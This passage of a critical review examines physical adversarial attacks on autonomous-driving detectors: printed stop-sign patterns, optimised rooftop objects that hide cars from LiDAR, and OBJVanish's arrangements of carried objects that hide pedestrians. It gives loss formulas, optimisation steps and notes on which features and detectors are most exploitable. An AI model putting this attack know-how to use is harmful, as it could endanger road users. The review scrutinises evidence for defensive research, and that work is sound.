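This helps to explain why an attack on camera detectors that succeeds in up to 98% of frames may still fail to affect tracking, a finding cited in the earlier review *SoK* (2022). Only 25.4% of the works in that review tested the effect on the whole driving system.

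Then there is braking. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs a distance of

$$d_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 35 mph (56 km/h) and 6 m/s² this is about 20 m. An object that the car first detects 15 m ahead causes a collision anyway, and hiding it over those last 15 m adds nothing except that the car hits it without slowing down. At the other end, an attack has nothing to do at distances where the detector cannot find the ordinary object. Wang and colleagues call the stretch in between the system-critical range.

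They measured how much this matters for printed stop signs with adversarial patterns, a camera-only problem. They filmed the signs from a real road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m and calculated how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. Then they reproduced those detection rates in the SVL simulator by randomly deleting detections, and had a complete driving system approach the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

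The existing attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in up to 71.2% of cases on average, yet the simulated car never ran it. Under one attack, YOLO v3 still detected the adversarial sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m away. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so detection at that range leaves enough distance to brake.

The 71.2% is misleading because it is a plain average of the miss rates in the nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector, YOLO v2, never found the ordinary sign either. The same calculation gives 66.4% for the ordinary sign, so the adversarial pattern added only about five percentage points.

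### Does detector-level success overstate the danger?

Wang and colleagues' first result is good evidence that an attack can have a high average success rate without changing what the car does. The high average may come from distances where a missed detection has no consequence, and a tracker can keep following the object through the remaining misses. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) draws the same conclusion from 121 papers. An error affects driving only if it persists through fusion, tracking and planning and occurs close enough to the car. Many published success rates don't account for any of these conditions.

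The second half of the stop-sign study suggests that an attack's average success rate against a detector can also understate its danger. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the system-critical range, and the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line rose from zero to about 70% on average. For one attack on YOLO v5, the success rate against the detector, averaged over all distances, rose only from 41% to 62%, but the violation rate at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%.

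An earlier attack, an adversarial T-shirt that hides pedestrians, caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs even before the redesign, and in 82% after it.

The critical part of the approach can be short. At 35 mph, a car goes from 35 to 20 m away from an object in about one second, or ten LiDAR scans. An object that goes undetected only in those scans could cause a crash, even if it is detected in most frames of the whole approach. The simulated stop-sign tests may understate this risk because they deleted each detection independently. Real misses tend to be consecutive because neighbouring frames look alike, and consecutive misses are what cause a tracker to lose an object.

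MSF-ADV's near-perfect miss rate might not hold for a full-size printed cone in front of real sensors. If it did, tracking would offer little protection, because Apollo needs four detections in a row to start a track, and an object that has never been detected has no existing track to outlast. The researchers also point out that automatic emergency braking is an imperfect backstop, though the article they cite for its failure rate concerns pedestrians.

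### Recent tests of whole driving systems

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) ran driving simulations in which the car ahead disappeared from the LiDAR detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, about four scans at ten a second. This led to collisions in 27.3% of motorway runs, compared with none when the detector worked normally. When the car reappeared, the software treated it as a new object, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average. A fallback that slows the car when detections become unstable cut the collision rate to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%.

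This supports the view that a brief gap can be enough, but only for the software tested. A tracker that waits for six misses, like Apollo's, would bridge a gap of four scans. The researchers also chose the length of the gaps, and no adversarial object produced them. The 27.3% is therefore the risk once a gap has occurred, and does not measure how often a real object would cause one.

A false detection can cause a crash in a different way, by making the car stop in front of traffic. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes tests in CARLA in which mirrors made Autoware detect obstacles that did not exist. The car stopped in every attack run and in none of the runs without an attack. Whenever another car was following, it hit the stopped car. Here the tracker helps the attacker, because it can retain a false obstacle between detections.

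*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), one of the few studies to test a real car, also used mirrors. It ran Autoware on a Kia Soul with a 128-line LiDAR, and in some tests the software controlled the car. The paper reports that the mirrors led to unsafe planning and control as well as detection errors. MSF-ADV lacks this kind of test. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the field, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still measures attacks by their effect on detection and depth estimates in a recorded dataset.

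## Cheng and colleagues' route from KITTI to CARLA to a printed object

Studies of adversarial objects differ in their detectors, simulators and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to unshared code and differences in hardware, and propose a common protocol. They tested roof-mounted objects against five detectors, on real scans and in CARLA, and included a plain sphere as a control. In CARLA, the sphere did about as well as the optimised shapes against three of the five detectors.

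### Three levels of testing

At the dataset level, Cheng and colleagues optimise an object on KITTI's training scenes and test it on other scenes. At the simulation level, they put the object into CARLA. Last, they run a small physical trial with a printed object, but leave this trial out of the formal protocol.

They took on the task that Tu and colleagues had set, hiding a car from detectors with an object on its roof. They started from the same sphere, 1.4 m across and 1 m high. The five detectors, all from the public toolbox OpenPCDet, had already been trained on KITTI. PointPillars and SECOND find and score boxes in a single stage. PointRCNN, PV-RCNN and Voxel R-CNN add a second stage that refines the boxes and scores them again.

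Cheng and colleagues designed their protocol to make results reproducible, but rebuilding their experiment would take some work. They say they provide open-source code, yet the paper's only software links lead to OpenPCDet and a CARLA tool. When they reproduced the original rooftop method, they themselves couldn't get the code for locating car roofs in KITTI, so they trained a replacement on another set of car models. Their figures for that method therefore come from a reconstruction that may differ from the original in detail.

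### Which number the optimiser lowers

A detector can miss a car because it puts the box in the wrong place or because it gives the box too little confidence. Cheng and colleagues compared losses that move the box, losses that lower its confidence, and losses that do both. Against PointPillars, lowering the confidence reduced precision by 23% to 26% in bird's-eye view, compared with about 16% for moving the box and 17% for doing both. Against Voxel R-CNN, every version reduced precision by about 15%.

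There are also several ways to lower confidence. The network first computes a raw number s, called a logit, and then converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

For a single proposal, the three main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{log}}=-\mathrm{IoU}\,\log(1-\sigma(s)),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}=\mathrm{IoU}\;\sigma(s),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}=\mathrm{IoU}\; s$$

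The log loss is the one that Tu and colleagues used. The three differ in which proposals they push hardest. This table gives the gradient with respect to the logit for a proposal with an IoU of 1:

| Confidence | Log loss | Score loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The algorithm rescales every step to a fixed length, so only the ratios within a column matter. Under the score loss, a doubtful proposal has about 25 times the influence of a near-certain one. Under the log loss, the near-certain proposal has twice the influence of the doubtful one.

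When Cheng and colleagues attacked PointRCNN's second stage through both position and confidence, the log loss cut precision by 25.6% and the score loss by 25.0%. These results don't support their reason for introducing the score loss, which was that they considered the log loss ineffective in a detector's second stage, where confidence is often close to 1.

### White-box results on KITTI

Cheng and colleagues' success rate is the relative loss of average precision. The table gives it in bird's-eye view for objects designed against the detector in question:

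| Detector | Precision without object | Plain sphere | Original rooftop method | Score loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 86.8 | 7.1% | 12.2% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| PointRCNN | 85.7 | 10.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| PV-RCNN | 88.9 | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 89.2 | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | 88.7 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The new objects beat both the sphere and the original method against every detector. The new losses probably contributed little to the improvement over the original method. With the old log loss but their own optimiser, Cheng and colleagues reached 25.5% against PointPillars, more than twice the original method's 12.2%. They had tuned the step size for each detector but left the original method at its published settings.

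The rates are higher when the evaluation compares boxes in 3D. Against PointPillars, the logit-loss object scored 44.3% and the sphere 26.3%. Height may explain much of the increase. If a detector extends a 1.5 m high box upwards by 65 cm to include part of the object, the 3D IoU drops just below 0.7, although the box is still perfect when seen from above. Some of the 3D successes could therefore be cars that the detector locates correctly but whose height it overestimates, which would hardly matter for braking.

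An object designed for one detector often did little against another. Objects designed against Voxel R-CNN had about the same effect on the other four detectors as the plain sphere:

| Tested on | Plain sphere | Best object designed against Voxel R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 1.8% |

These objects may well have stayed almost spherical, because the optimiser took steps for Voxel R-CNN, PV-RCNN and SECOND that were a tenth as long as for PointPillars and a hundredth as long as for PointRCNN. If so, small dents could have caused the 15% loss in Voxel R-CNN's precision without affecting the other detectors. A real sensor's errors would blur such dents before any larger features.

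Objects designed against PointPillars transferred best, reaching up to 21.2% against PointRCNN. The black-box attack, which accepts a step only if it also lowers the loss on the target detector, did worse, reaching 10.7% against PointRCNN with PointPillars as the substitute, hardly more than the sphere. Rejecting so many steps may have left the shape close to where it started.

The area seen from above was the only property Cheng and colleagues measured that had a consistent relationship with transfer in bird's-eye view. Objects with a larger area transferred better, while volume, smoothness and the distance the vertices had moved showed no such pattern. This slightly complicates the sphere control, because the limits on the vertices form a box, and a shape that filled it would cover 27% more area than the sphere.

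### A simulated copy of KITTI

Cheng and colleagues used KITTI-CARLA to test whether the objects still worked on other data. To build this dataset, Deschaud (2021) drove a virtual car through seven CARLA towns with a copy of KITTI's sensors and saved 5,000 LiDAR scans in each. The simulated Velodyne has 64 lasers, a range of 80 m and about 130,000 points per rotation. The simulation ran at 1,000 steps a second, so each scan combines 100 slices and includes the distortion from the car's own movement. According to Deschaud's download page, the dataset's licence allows non-commercial use but no derivative works, so other groups can repeat the test but may not be able to share the altered scans.

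The virtual sensor sits 1.8 m above the ground, and its highest beam points 2 degrees upwards. At 7 m that beam is only about 2 m high, so it passes below nearly half of a metre-tall object on a 1.5 m roof. At 15 m the sensor misses less than 20 cm of the object. The detector therefore receives points from a different part of the shape as the car gets closer, and the same is true with the real Velodyne.

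KITTI-CARLA marks which points belong to cars but has no 3D boxes, because Deschaud built it for labelling individual points and estimating the sensor's movement. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran each detector on the scans without any adversarial object and kept the boxes that overlapped the car points by more than 70%. They used these boxes as the ground truth for testing the same detector.

This has some odd consequences:

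- Cars that the detector missed on the unaltered scans drop out of the test. Each detector also has its own list of cars, so the rates do not rank the detectors fairly.
- If a detector misses a car at first but finds it when the object is present, the correct detection counts as a false one.
- Every box starts with an IoU of 1. A box for a 4 m car can slide 71 cm before it counts as a miss, whereas a box that was already 44 cm out of place could slide only another 26 cm.

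The last point makes the attack look weaker, since an object has to displace the box further. There was also a good reason to avoid CARLA's own boxes. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) tested a Voxel R-CNN trained on KITTI on their own CARLA scans. The detector's precision in bird's-eye view was 76.3 when they used CARLA's boxes, with faulty sizes corrected, as ground truth. It rose to 89.0 on the same point clouds when they shrank the boxes to imitate how people label real scans.

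### The sphere catches up

Every detector lost far more precision on KITTI-CARLA than on KITTI. PointPillars lost 60.2% with the original rooftop method's object and 67.9% with the score-loss object. For the other four detectors, the bird's-eye-view rates were:

| Detector | Plain sphere | Original rooftop method | Score loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 33.5% | 35.8% | 41.8% | 46.0% |
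| PV-RCNN | 37.9% | 25.4% | 35.5% | 37.6% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 29.1% | 27.3% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| SECOND | 43.9% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 42.9% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their mesh transfers well from KITTI to CARLA, but in CARLA it kept a clear lead over the control sphere only against PointRCNN, at 12.5 percentage points. Against SECOND, the mesh's success rate rose from 7.8% on KITTI to 43% in CARLA, while the sphere's rose from 1.3% to 43.9%. The optimised shape therefore added 6.5 points on KITTI and nothing in CARLA. Its advantage also disappeared against PV-RCNN and against Voxel R-CNN, where it had been almost 14 points on KITTI.

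The attack transferred to CARLA in the sense that a large object on the roof hides simulated cars, but the optimised details mostly did not transfer. Cheng and colleagues point out that rooftop objects strongly affect the detectors in CARLA and that the sphere scored highest against PV-RCNN and SECOND. Tu and colleagues had found that a random rooftop object reduces detection accuracy only slightly, which agrees with the sphere's results on KITTI but not with those in CARLA.

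Domain shift is one possible explanation. A detector trained on real scans may still find a simulated car, but with lower confidence. Suppose that a sphere on the roof lowers the logit of every box by 2. A car detected with a confidence of 0.95 drops to 0.72 and remains easy to detect. The same reduction takes a car from 0.4 to 0.08, low enough for many detectors to discard it.

The results from Marcus and colleagues suggest one reason why CARLA's cars are less convincing. Their KITTI-trained Voxel R-CNN had a bird's-eye-view precision of 91.2 on KITTI's own scans, but 82.9 on CARLA scans with solid car windows. When they changed the simulation so that the beams passed through the glass, precision rose to 89.0, with a gain of ten points for the hardest cars. They infer that the holes left by windows are a strong clue that a car is present. Deschaud mentions no such change to the standard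 simulator, so the cars in KITTI-CARLA probably lack this clue.

This shows that a fault in the simulation of ordinary cars can be large enough to matter. Researchers could wrongly attribute its effect to a roof object, because the detector had already lost some of the evidence that would have outweighed the object. Nobody has repeated the rooftop test with transparent glass, so it is unproven that the windows caused the sphere's success.

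The optimised shapes probably lost their advantage for a related reason. If the objects designed against Voxel R-CNN, PV-RCNN and SECOND were spheres with small dents, the dents suited how those detectors respond to KITTI's noisy, irregular scans. CARLA changed the points on the cars and the height of each beam, and the dented spheres then had much the same effect on the detectors as plain ones. A real street would also differ from KITTI, though not necessarily in the same way.

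### Setting every intensity to zero

Cheng and colleagues set the intensity of every point to zero to isolate the effect of geometry. They note that intensity values vary between sensors and that a detector may learn patterns that hold for only one sensor.

For a network trained on real intensities, a scan full of zeros represents a scene in which nothing reflects much light. This can greatly reduce accuracy in some tasks. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) tested Cylinder3D, a network that labels individual LiDAR points, and reported that its IoU for cars fell by 73 percentage points when all intensities were zero.

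Zeroed intensity seems to have affected the car detectors in Cheng and colleagues' test much less, at least on KITTI. If the baseline precision of 86 to 89 was measured with zeroed intensity, the detectors clearly worked without it. If the baseline comes from scans with normal intensity, the zeros and the sphere together lowered the precision of Voxel R-CNN and SECOND by only about 1%. Zeroed intensity therefore probably doesn't explain the large losses in CARLA, although it could weaken a detector more when the cars already differ from its training data.

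The alternatives have problems too. CARLA's own intensity depends only on distance, so *MirrorGuard* had to set reflectivity from measurements of real mirrors and boards. Marcus and colleagues estimated intensity from camera images and the angle of each surface. A detector trained with these estimates did slightly better on simulated scans, but its bird's-eye-view precision on real scans fell from 77.6 to 73.5. Even real intensity can make results worse. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) found that detectors trained on the nuScenes dataset did worse on a new dataset when they used intensity, although the same type of LiDAR had recorded both.

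Setting intensity to zero is therefore sensible for comparing shapes, but the simulated result doesn't account for the object's material. On a real car roof, a pale plastic print would return a patch of unusually bright points, which might make a detector that uses intensity more or less likely to miss the car.

### Four driving scenarios

In the remaining simulated test, which used moving traffic, Cheng and colleagues imported the objects into CARLA as meshes and mounted them on a car in four scripted situations. In one, the car cuts in ahead of the vehicle carrying the LiDAR. In two others, the LiDAR vehicle follows the car, once with an unexpected obstacle and once without. In the last, the car is partly hidden from view, and the LiDAR vehicle has to overtake another car to keep following it.

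They ran each scenario with a noise-free LiDAR and again with Gaussian noise that had a standard deviation of 0.2, presumably in metres. The scores are PointPillars' average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, counting only detections with a confidence above 0.4:

| Scenario | No object | Sphere | Logit loss | No object, noise | Sphere, noise | Logit loss, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
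| Following, with obstacle | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Following | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Overtaking to follow | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The optimised shapes clearly outperformed the sphere in this test. Without noise, the logit-loss object reduced the detector's precision by 34% to 46%, and the score-loss object did about as well. The sphere reduced it by at most 27%. But the detector was PointPillars, which Cheng and colleagues had found the most vulnerable. They report no driving scenarios for PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN or SECOND, three detectors against which the optimised shapes had no advantage over the sphere on KITTI-CARLA.

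Noise improved detection of the car without an object in three of the four scenarios, most of all in the overtaking scenario, where the score rose from 0.35 to 0.51. Sensor errors should normally make detection harder. One possible reason for the improvement is that PointPillars was trained on real, noisy scans, so slightly rough cars resembled its training data more than perfectly smooth ones did. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* supports this indirectly. In that study, detectors trained on simulated scans lost around 14% in average precision on real ones, and adding simulated noise reduced the loss.

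Marcus and colleagues saw no such benefit when they tested their KITTI-trained detector on CARLA scans. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed its precision in bird's-eye view only from 89.9 to 89.8. They explain that sorting points into voxels absorbs most small errors. PointPillars also groups points, so the large gains in Cheng and colleagues' test may have another cause, such as differences in traffic between runs. Their paper gives no repeat runs or error margins that would help to test this.

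With noise, the logit-loss object's success rate rose to between 59% and 77%, and the sphere's rose to between 35% and 51%. In three of the scenarios, the higher baseline (the score without an object) accounts for little or none of the logit-loss object's increase. When the car cuts in, for example, the rate is 77%, and it would still be 72% if the baseline had stayed at 0.61. In the overtaking scenario, the baseline accounts for most of the rise from 34% to 59%, because the rate would be only 40% if the baseline had stayed at 0.35.

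The optimised object kept its lead over the sphere despite an error of 20 cm, ten times the accuracy quoted for the RS-LiDAR-16. An error that large would hide any fine relief on the surface. If the noise shifts points along the beams, as CARLA's built-in noise does, it doesn't change the object's outline from the sensor's viewpoint. The object therefore probably works against PointPillars because of coarse features, such as its outline or overall size. A printer could reproduce such features quite easily, which makes PointPillars the most promising of the five detectors for a physical test.

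The scenarios involve cutting in and overtaking, but they measure only detection. Without figures for braking, near misses or collisions, they provide no evidence of whether a car would crash.

### A printed object on a small car

For the physical trial, Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one of the objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a LiDAR mounted on another car. A figure shows the scene and its point cloud next to a similar scene in CARLA. They say the trial demonstrates the object's effect on a physical detection system, and conclude that simulation can be "an effective proxy for physical feasibility".

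The published evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper gives no success rate, number of scans or distance for the trial, and does not name the LiDAR or the detector. It reports no result for the car without the object or with a printed sphere. The similar-looking point clouds show that CARLA can roughly reproduce a scan of a car with something on its roof, but not whether the detector would miss the car equally often in simulation and on the road. Detection may depend on a few points that look unimportant to a person.

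Testing with a small car also raises the same scale problem as MSF-ADV's miniature cone, because the object has to shrink with the vehicle while the sensor's errors stay the same size. One successful print is also not enough to establish that designs with higher scores in CARLA work better in reality.

Cheng and colleagues left physical tests out of their protocol because such tests are complex and costly and have no standard set-up. They add that tests with actual vehicles are hard to organise and reproduce. These are fair reasons to leave them out of a benchmark that many laboratories should be able to run. LiDAR-Adv's road test and AE-Morpher's cardboard trials used different sensors, vehicles and distances, so their percentages are difficult to compare.

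The protocol still needs a physical check on its simulated scores, and the control object, a plain sphere, would be an easy place to start because testing it requires no adversarial object. The sphere reduces SECOND's precision by 1.3% on KITTI and by 43.9% on KITTI-CARLA. Driving past parked cars with and without a ball of that size on their roofs would show which figure is closer to the real effect.

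## OBJVanish, pedestrians carrying everyday objects in CARLA and on a test field

*OBJVanish* describes an attack that avoids the size limits of 3D printing. A computer chooses an arrangement of ordinary objects, such as an umbrella or a backpack, for a person to carry so that LiDAR detectors miss the person. The researchers tested the attack on the same six types of detector in CARLA and with real people on a test field. Against PointRCNN, it succeeded in 94.6% of cases in CARLA and 84.6% on the field.

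The gap of ten percentage points between simulation and the physical test may partly reflect changes in the sensor and the scenes. Much of the effect also doesn't depend on careful design, since pedestrians carrying randomly chosen objects already escaped detection 71.0% of the time.

These measurements come from the October 2025 version of the paper. The researchers presented a later version, under a new title, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They described the objects as "truly invisible" to LiDAR detectors in the first abstract and as "effectively invisible" in the second. The later wording fits the measured rates better.

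### What makes a pedestrian hard to detect

The researchers first used CARLA to find out which features of a pedestrian affect detection. They made 100 pedestrian models and placed them in three of CARLA's maps, with a virtual sensor configured like KITTI's. Fifty models had changes to their shape, the way their parts connect, or the intensity of their points. The other fifty carried combinations of objects.

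All six detectors came from OpenPCDet, the toolbox that Cheng and colleagues had used. PointRCNN and IA-SSD work on raw points, and SAFDNet and VoxelNeXt use voxels. The researchers class the other two, HEDNet and PDV, as mixed detectors. The researchers started with versions trained on KITTI and trained them further for their own simulated and real scenes.

Carried objects had the largest effect. In the first scene, PDV's detection rate fell from 81.3% for unchanged pedestrians to 21.1% for pedestrians carrying objects. Changing only one feature of the pedestrian did not produce an attack that worked across detectors. The intensity result is hard to apply to real clothing because CARLA computes intensity from distance alone, and any other value must be set by hand.

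The 81.3% means that PDV failed to properly detect almost one in five pedestrians carrying nothing, and OBJVanish does not subtract such failures from its attack success rates.

In another experiment, the researchers placed plain cubes over parts of the body. Averaged over the six detectors, a cube led to a miss in 80.4% of cases when it covered the torso, 78.1% when it covered the feet, and 52.3% when it covered the head. The researchers suggest that covering the feet removes the evidence that a person is standing on the ground.

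The rates depend on the size of the cubes, since a large enough cube would hide any pedestrian. Still, cubes with unoptimised surfaces defeated detectors of quite different designs, because they block the beams that would have hit the body and return points from a flat face instead.

### From a sentence to a 3D person

The attack searches over text prompts that each combine a verb, an object and a position, as in a person "pushing a wheelchair in front of the body". The 7 verbs, 13 objects and 8 positions make 728 combinations, many of them absurd.

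A generator called LGM (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the text into a 3D model. An image generator produces four views of the subject, 90 degrees apart. A second network then converts the views into up to 65,536 Gaussians, soft-edged blobs that each have a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. This takes about five seconds. A further step of about a minute can turn the blobs into a mesh.

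The optimiser adjusts the prompt as follows:

1. A text encoder converts each prompt i into an array of numbers, its embedding $E_i$.
2. The optimiser gives each prompt a weight $w_i$ and mixes the embeddings.
3. The generator makes a 3D person from the mixture.
4. A simulated LiDAR scans the person, and the detector processes the scan.
5. The optimiser changes the weights so as to lower the detector's confidence, and repeats.

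The mixture is

$$E=\sum_i w_i E_i$$

The generator and the detector stay fixed. Choosing a word is normally a discrete step with no gradient, so OBJVanish uses Gumbel-softmax, which makes random choices that are nearly discrete but still give the optimiser a gradient.

Their loss is the confidence of the strongest box that overlaps the true one by more than a threshold, for which they give 0.5 as an example, with a floor of 0.1:

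$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(\max_{i:\,\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b^*)>0.5} c_i,\;0.1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of box $b_i$, and $b^*$ is the true box. Tu and colleagues' loss sums over all the plausible proposals, whereas this one depends only on the strongest. The researchers say that the floor keeps the gradient flowing, but the floor is a constant, so the gradient is zero once every well-placed box has a confidence below 0.1 or no well-placed box is left.

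This matters because of how the researchers count successes. A detection requires an IoU above 0.5, and an attack succeeds only if the detector returns no box or the IoU is below 0.1. Anything in between counts as neither, such as a predicted box of the right size that is 27 to 65 cm too far forward for a pedestrian whose box is 80 cm long. A car would probably still brake for that box, so it is sensible not to count it as a successful attack. This rule is stricter than that of Tu and colleagues, who count a displaced box as a success.

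With a threshold of 0.5 in the loss, however, pushing a box from the middle range down to a real miss does not reduce the loss. The middle range also prevents a simple conversion between the two kinds of rate. PDV's detection rate of 21.1% means that the objects hid at most 78.9% of the pedestrians, and the true figure could be much lower.

### How much the search adds

The researchers compared several ways of choosing a prompt to see what the search contributed. They optimised against PointRCNN and averaged the success rate over all six detectors. The figures after the ± sign appear to be the spread between detectors.

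| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random prompt | 71.0% ± 6.6 |
| Optimising the verb only | 62.8% ± 4.7 |
| Optimising the verb and the object | 77.3% ± 8.8 |
| Changing the embedding freely | 78% ± 11.2 |
| Optimising verb, object and position | 87.7% ± 7.9 |

The full search beat a random prompt by about 17 percentage points but beat the cube over the torso by only about seven, although the cubes may have been tested in different scenes. Optimising the verb alone did worse than choosing at random, so either the comparison is noisy or the search can get stuck on a poor choice.

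Free changes to the embedding should do at least as well as any prompt, because they include everything a prompt can express. They came out almost ten points lower, which suggests that the searches did not get close to the best possible attack.

The published settings also raise doubt about how much the gradient guided the search. The researchers ran 300 steps of Adam, an optimisation algorithm, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam usually changes each number by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a word's score could change by roughly 0.03 in total. By itself, that would change the odds between two words by about 6% at most. Unless another setting amplified the scores, the search may have depended mostly on the random choices in Gumbel-softmax.

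OBJVanish could have checked this more directly by generating a model from each of the 728 prompts, which would have shown where the optimised prompt ranks. At one model per step, that would have taken about two and a half times as many models as a single run.

The researchers also compared their attack with earlier ones in CARLA, using PointRCNN as the detector. Their version of Tu and colleagues' method scored 79.3%, and two methods that edit the recorded points scored 64.2% and 62.9%. In their own tests, Tu and colleagues hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN. The CARLA comparison took its scenes from a different source, defined success differently and presumably targeted pedestrians, so it isn't a replication.

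The study's most surprising result is the 71.0% for random prompts. If it held on the road, LiDAR detectors would miss most people who carry an umbrella or push a wheelchair, which would be a bigger problem than any attack. Carried objects could plausibly make detection somewhat harder. *LidarGait* (2022) presents a system that uses LiDAR scans to recognise people by their walk. It outperformed rival methods except when people carried umbrellas, because the umbrellas misaligned the images made from the scans. But recognising a particular person is much harder than detecting that someone is there.

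Part of the 71.0% may come from the image generator. OBJVanish notes that the four views can disagree because the generator has no underlying 3D model to keep them consistent. It shows people with inconsistent geometry and an umbrella far from the leg it was supposed to be next to, and it adds that the same prompt can give different results each time. A detector may miss a badly formed figure because it doesn't look like a person, which isn't a problem with real pedestrians. The right control would be people made by the same generator with nothing in their hands.

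### Thirteen objects instead of a printer

The researchers rejected 3D printing because a human-sized print is difficult and expensive. They limited the design to 13 everyday objects for which they had 3D models and arranged the real objects to resemble the generated design.

This removes most of the fabrication error, but the material is whatever the manufacturer used, and the difference between the design and what a sensor scans now comes from how the objects are arranged. The 13 objects may not be able to reproduce the generated shape in any combination.

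To find the closest match, the researchers optimise a weight for each object, then use the weights to adjust the objects' positions, rotations and scales. One weight per object can't determine all of these, because position and orientation take three numbers each, so a further rule or a person's judgement has to supply the rest. Changing the scale of a real object, such as a guitar case, also means replacing it with one of a different size.

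A simulated mesh can keep the same posture indefinitely, but a real person carrying the object swings their arms, shifts their grip and takes about two steps a second. A sensor making ten scans a second therefore records a different posture in each scan. Tilting a 60 cm tall board by 10 degrees about its centre moves its upper edge by about 5 cm. That would ruin a design that depends on fine surface detail, like some of the dented shapes in earlier studies. It matters far less if the board works by covering the torso, because a tilted board still covers most of it.

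Posture may affect detection even without an object. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that detectors were more likely to detect real pedestrians who were moving and less likely to detect those who were standing, sitting or lying down. The pattern was strongest for PointPillars. These are correlations, and people who stand still may differ in other ways, for example by standing in groups. Still, an unusual posture adopted to carry an object could cause some of the misses attributed to the object.

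The error can make a participant easier or harder to detect. For example, someone who holds an umbrella too low may be harder to detect because it covers more of the torso than the design intended. We can't tell from the success rate alone whether a participant reproduced the design or was hidden by a different arrangement that also worked. To separate the effects, someone would have to scan each participant in the intended posture, simulate the same posture with the same objects, and compare the points.

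### On the test field

For the physical test, the researchers parked a car with a RoboSense RS-Ruby, a 128-beam LiDAR, on a test field for autonomous vehicles. One of five participants carried the adversarial object, and the researchers evaluated ten poses as that person walked towards the car. They recorded and labelled about 5,000 frames, which they used to train the detectors further.

The standard conditions were 128 beams, a walk towards the car, sunshine and slow movement. The other columns change one condition at a time:

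| Detector | Standard | 64 beams | 32 beams | Walking across | Cloudy | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 84.6% | 85.2% | 94.3% | 77.5% | 85.3% | 81.4% |
| IA-SSD | 90.3% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 80.9% | 92.8% | 91.5% |
| SAFDNet | 86.7% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| VoxelNeXt | 90.6% | 91.1% | 95.0% | 78.2% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| HEDNet | 85.3% | 88.3% | 92.5% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 86.4% |
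| PDV | 81.6% | 85.7% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

The researchers' table has "VoxelNet" in the fourth row, the name of an older detector, but their description of the tests lists VoxelNeXt.

These rates are high for a test with real people and a good sensor, and they hold for six detectors. The attack's contribution is uncertain because the field results include no detection rate for a participant walking the same route empty-handed. The other four participants could have provided one. If they walked in the same scenes, many frames contain ordinary pedestrians next to the adversarial one, and counting how often the detectors found them would have needed no extra recording. A participant carrying a randomly chosen object would have been an even better control, given how well random prompts did in CARLA.

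The further training also makes the result harder to interpret. It should help the detectors with the new sensor and site, which makes the attack harder and the result more impressive. But if the training frames showed only people without objects, the detectors may have learned to recognise only a narrow range of pedestrians on that field. If the training and test frames overlapped, the detectors had already been trained on examples of the attack. Even without overlap, training and test frames could be nearly identical, because 5,000 frames at ten frames a second is just over eight minutes of recording.

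Walking across the car's view reduced the success rate against every detector, by 3.5 to 12.4 percentage points. An object held in front of the body covers the torso when the person faces the car, but leaves much of it exposed from the side. Pedestrians crossing the road are usually side-on to approaching traffic, so the lower rates are probably the relevant ones for them.

Weather made little difference, at most 2.5 points in either direction. This is unsurprising, because a LiDAR emits its own light and the test compared only sunshine with cloud, not rain or fog. OBJVanish describes the effects of weather and vehicle speed as similar to those in its simulations. However, CARLA's LiDAR code has no weather setting, so the simulations can't independently support the weather result. The real car was parked, so "fast" and "slow" presumably describe how the participant walked.

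Because the car was stationary, the test also didn't involve braking. A tracker's response depends on whether misses are consecutive, but the rates combine all the distances of an approach and don't show this. The researchers acknowledge that they attacked only LiDAR, and a system that also used a camera might well have detected the person.

### Where the 32 and 64 beams came from

The success rate rose as the number of beams fell, which the researchers attribute to weaker detection. They name only one sensor, with 128 beams, and do not explain how they obtained the results for 32 and 64 beams. They may have deleted beams from the recorded scans or used other sensors.

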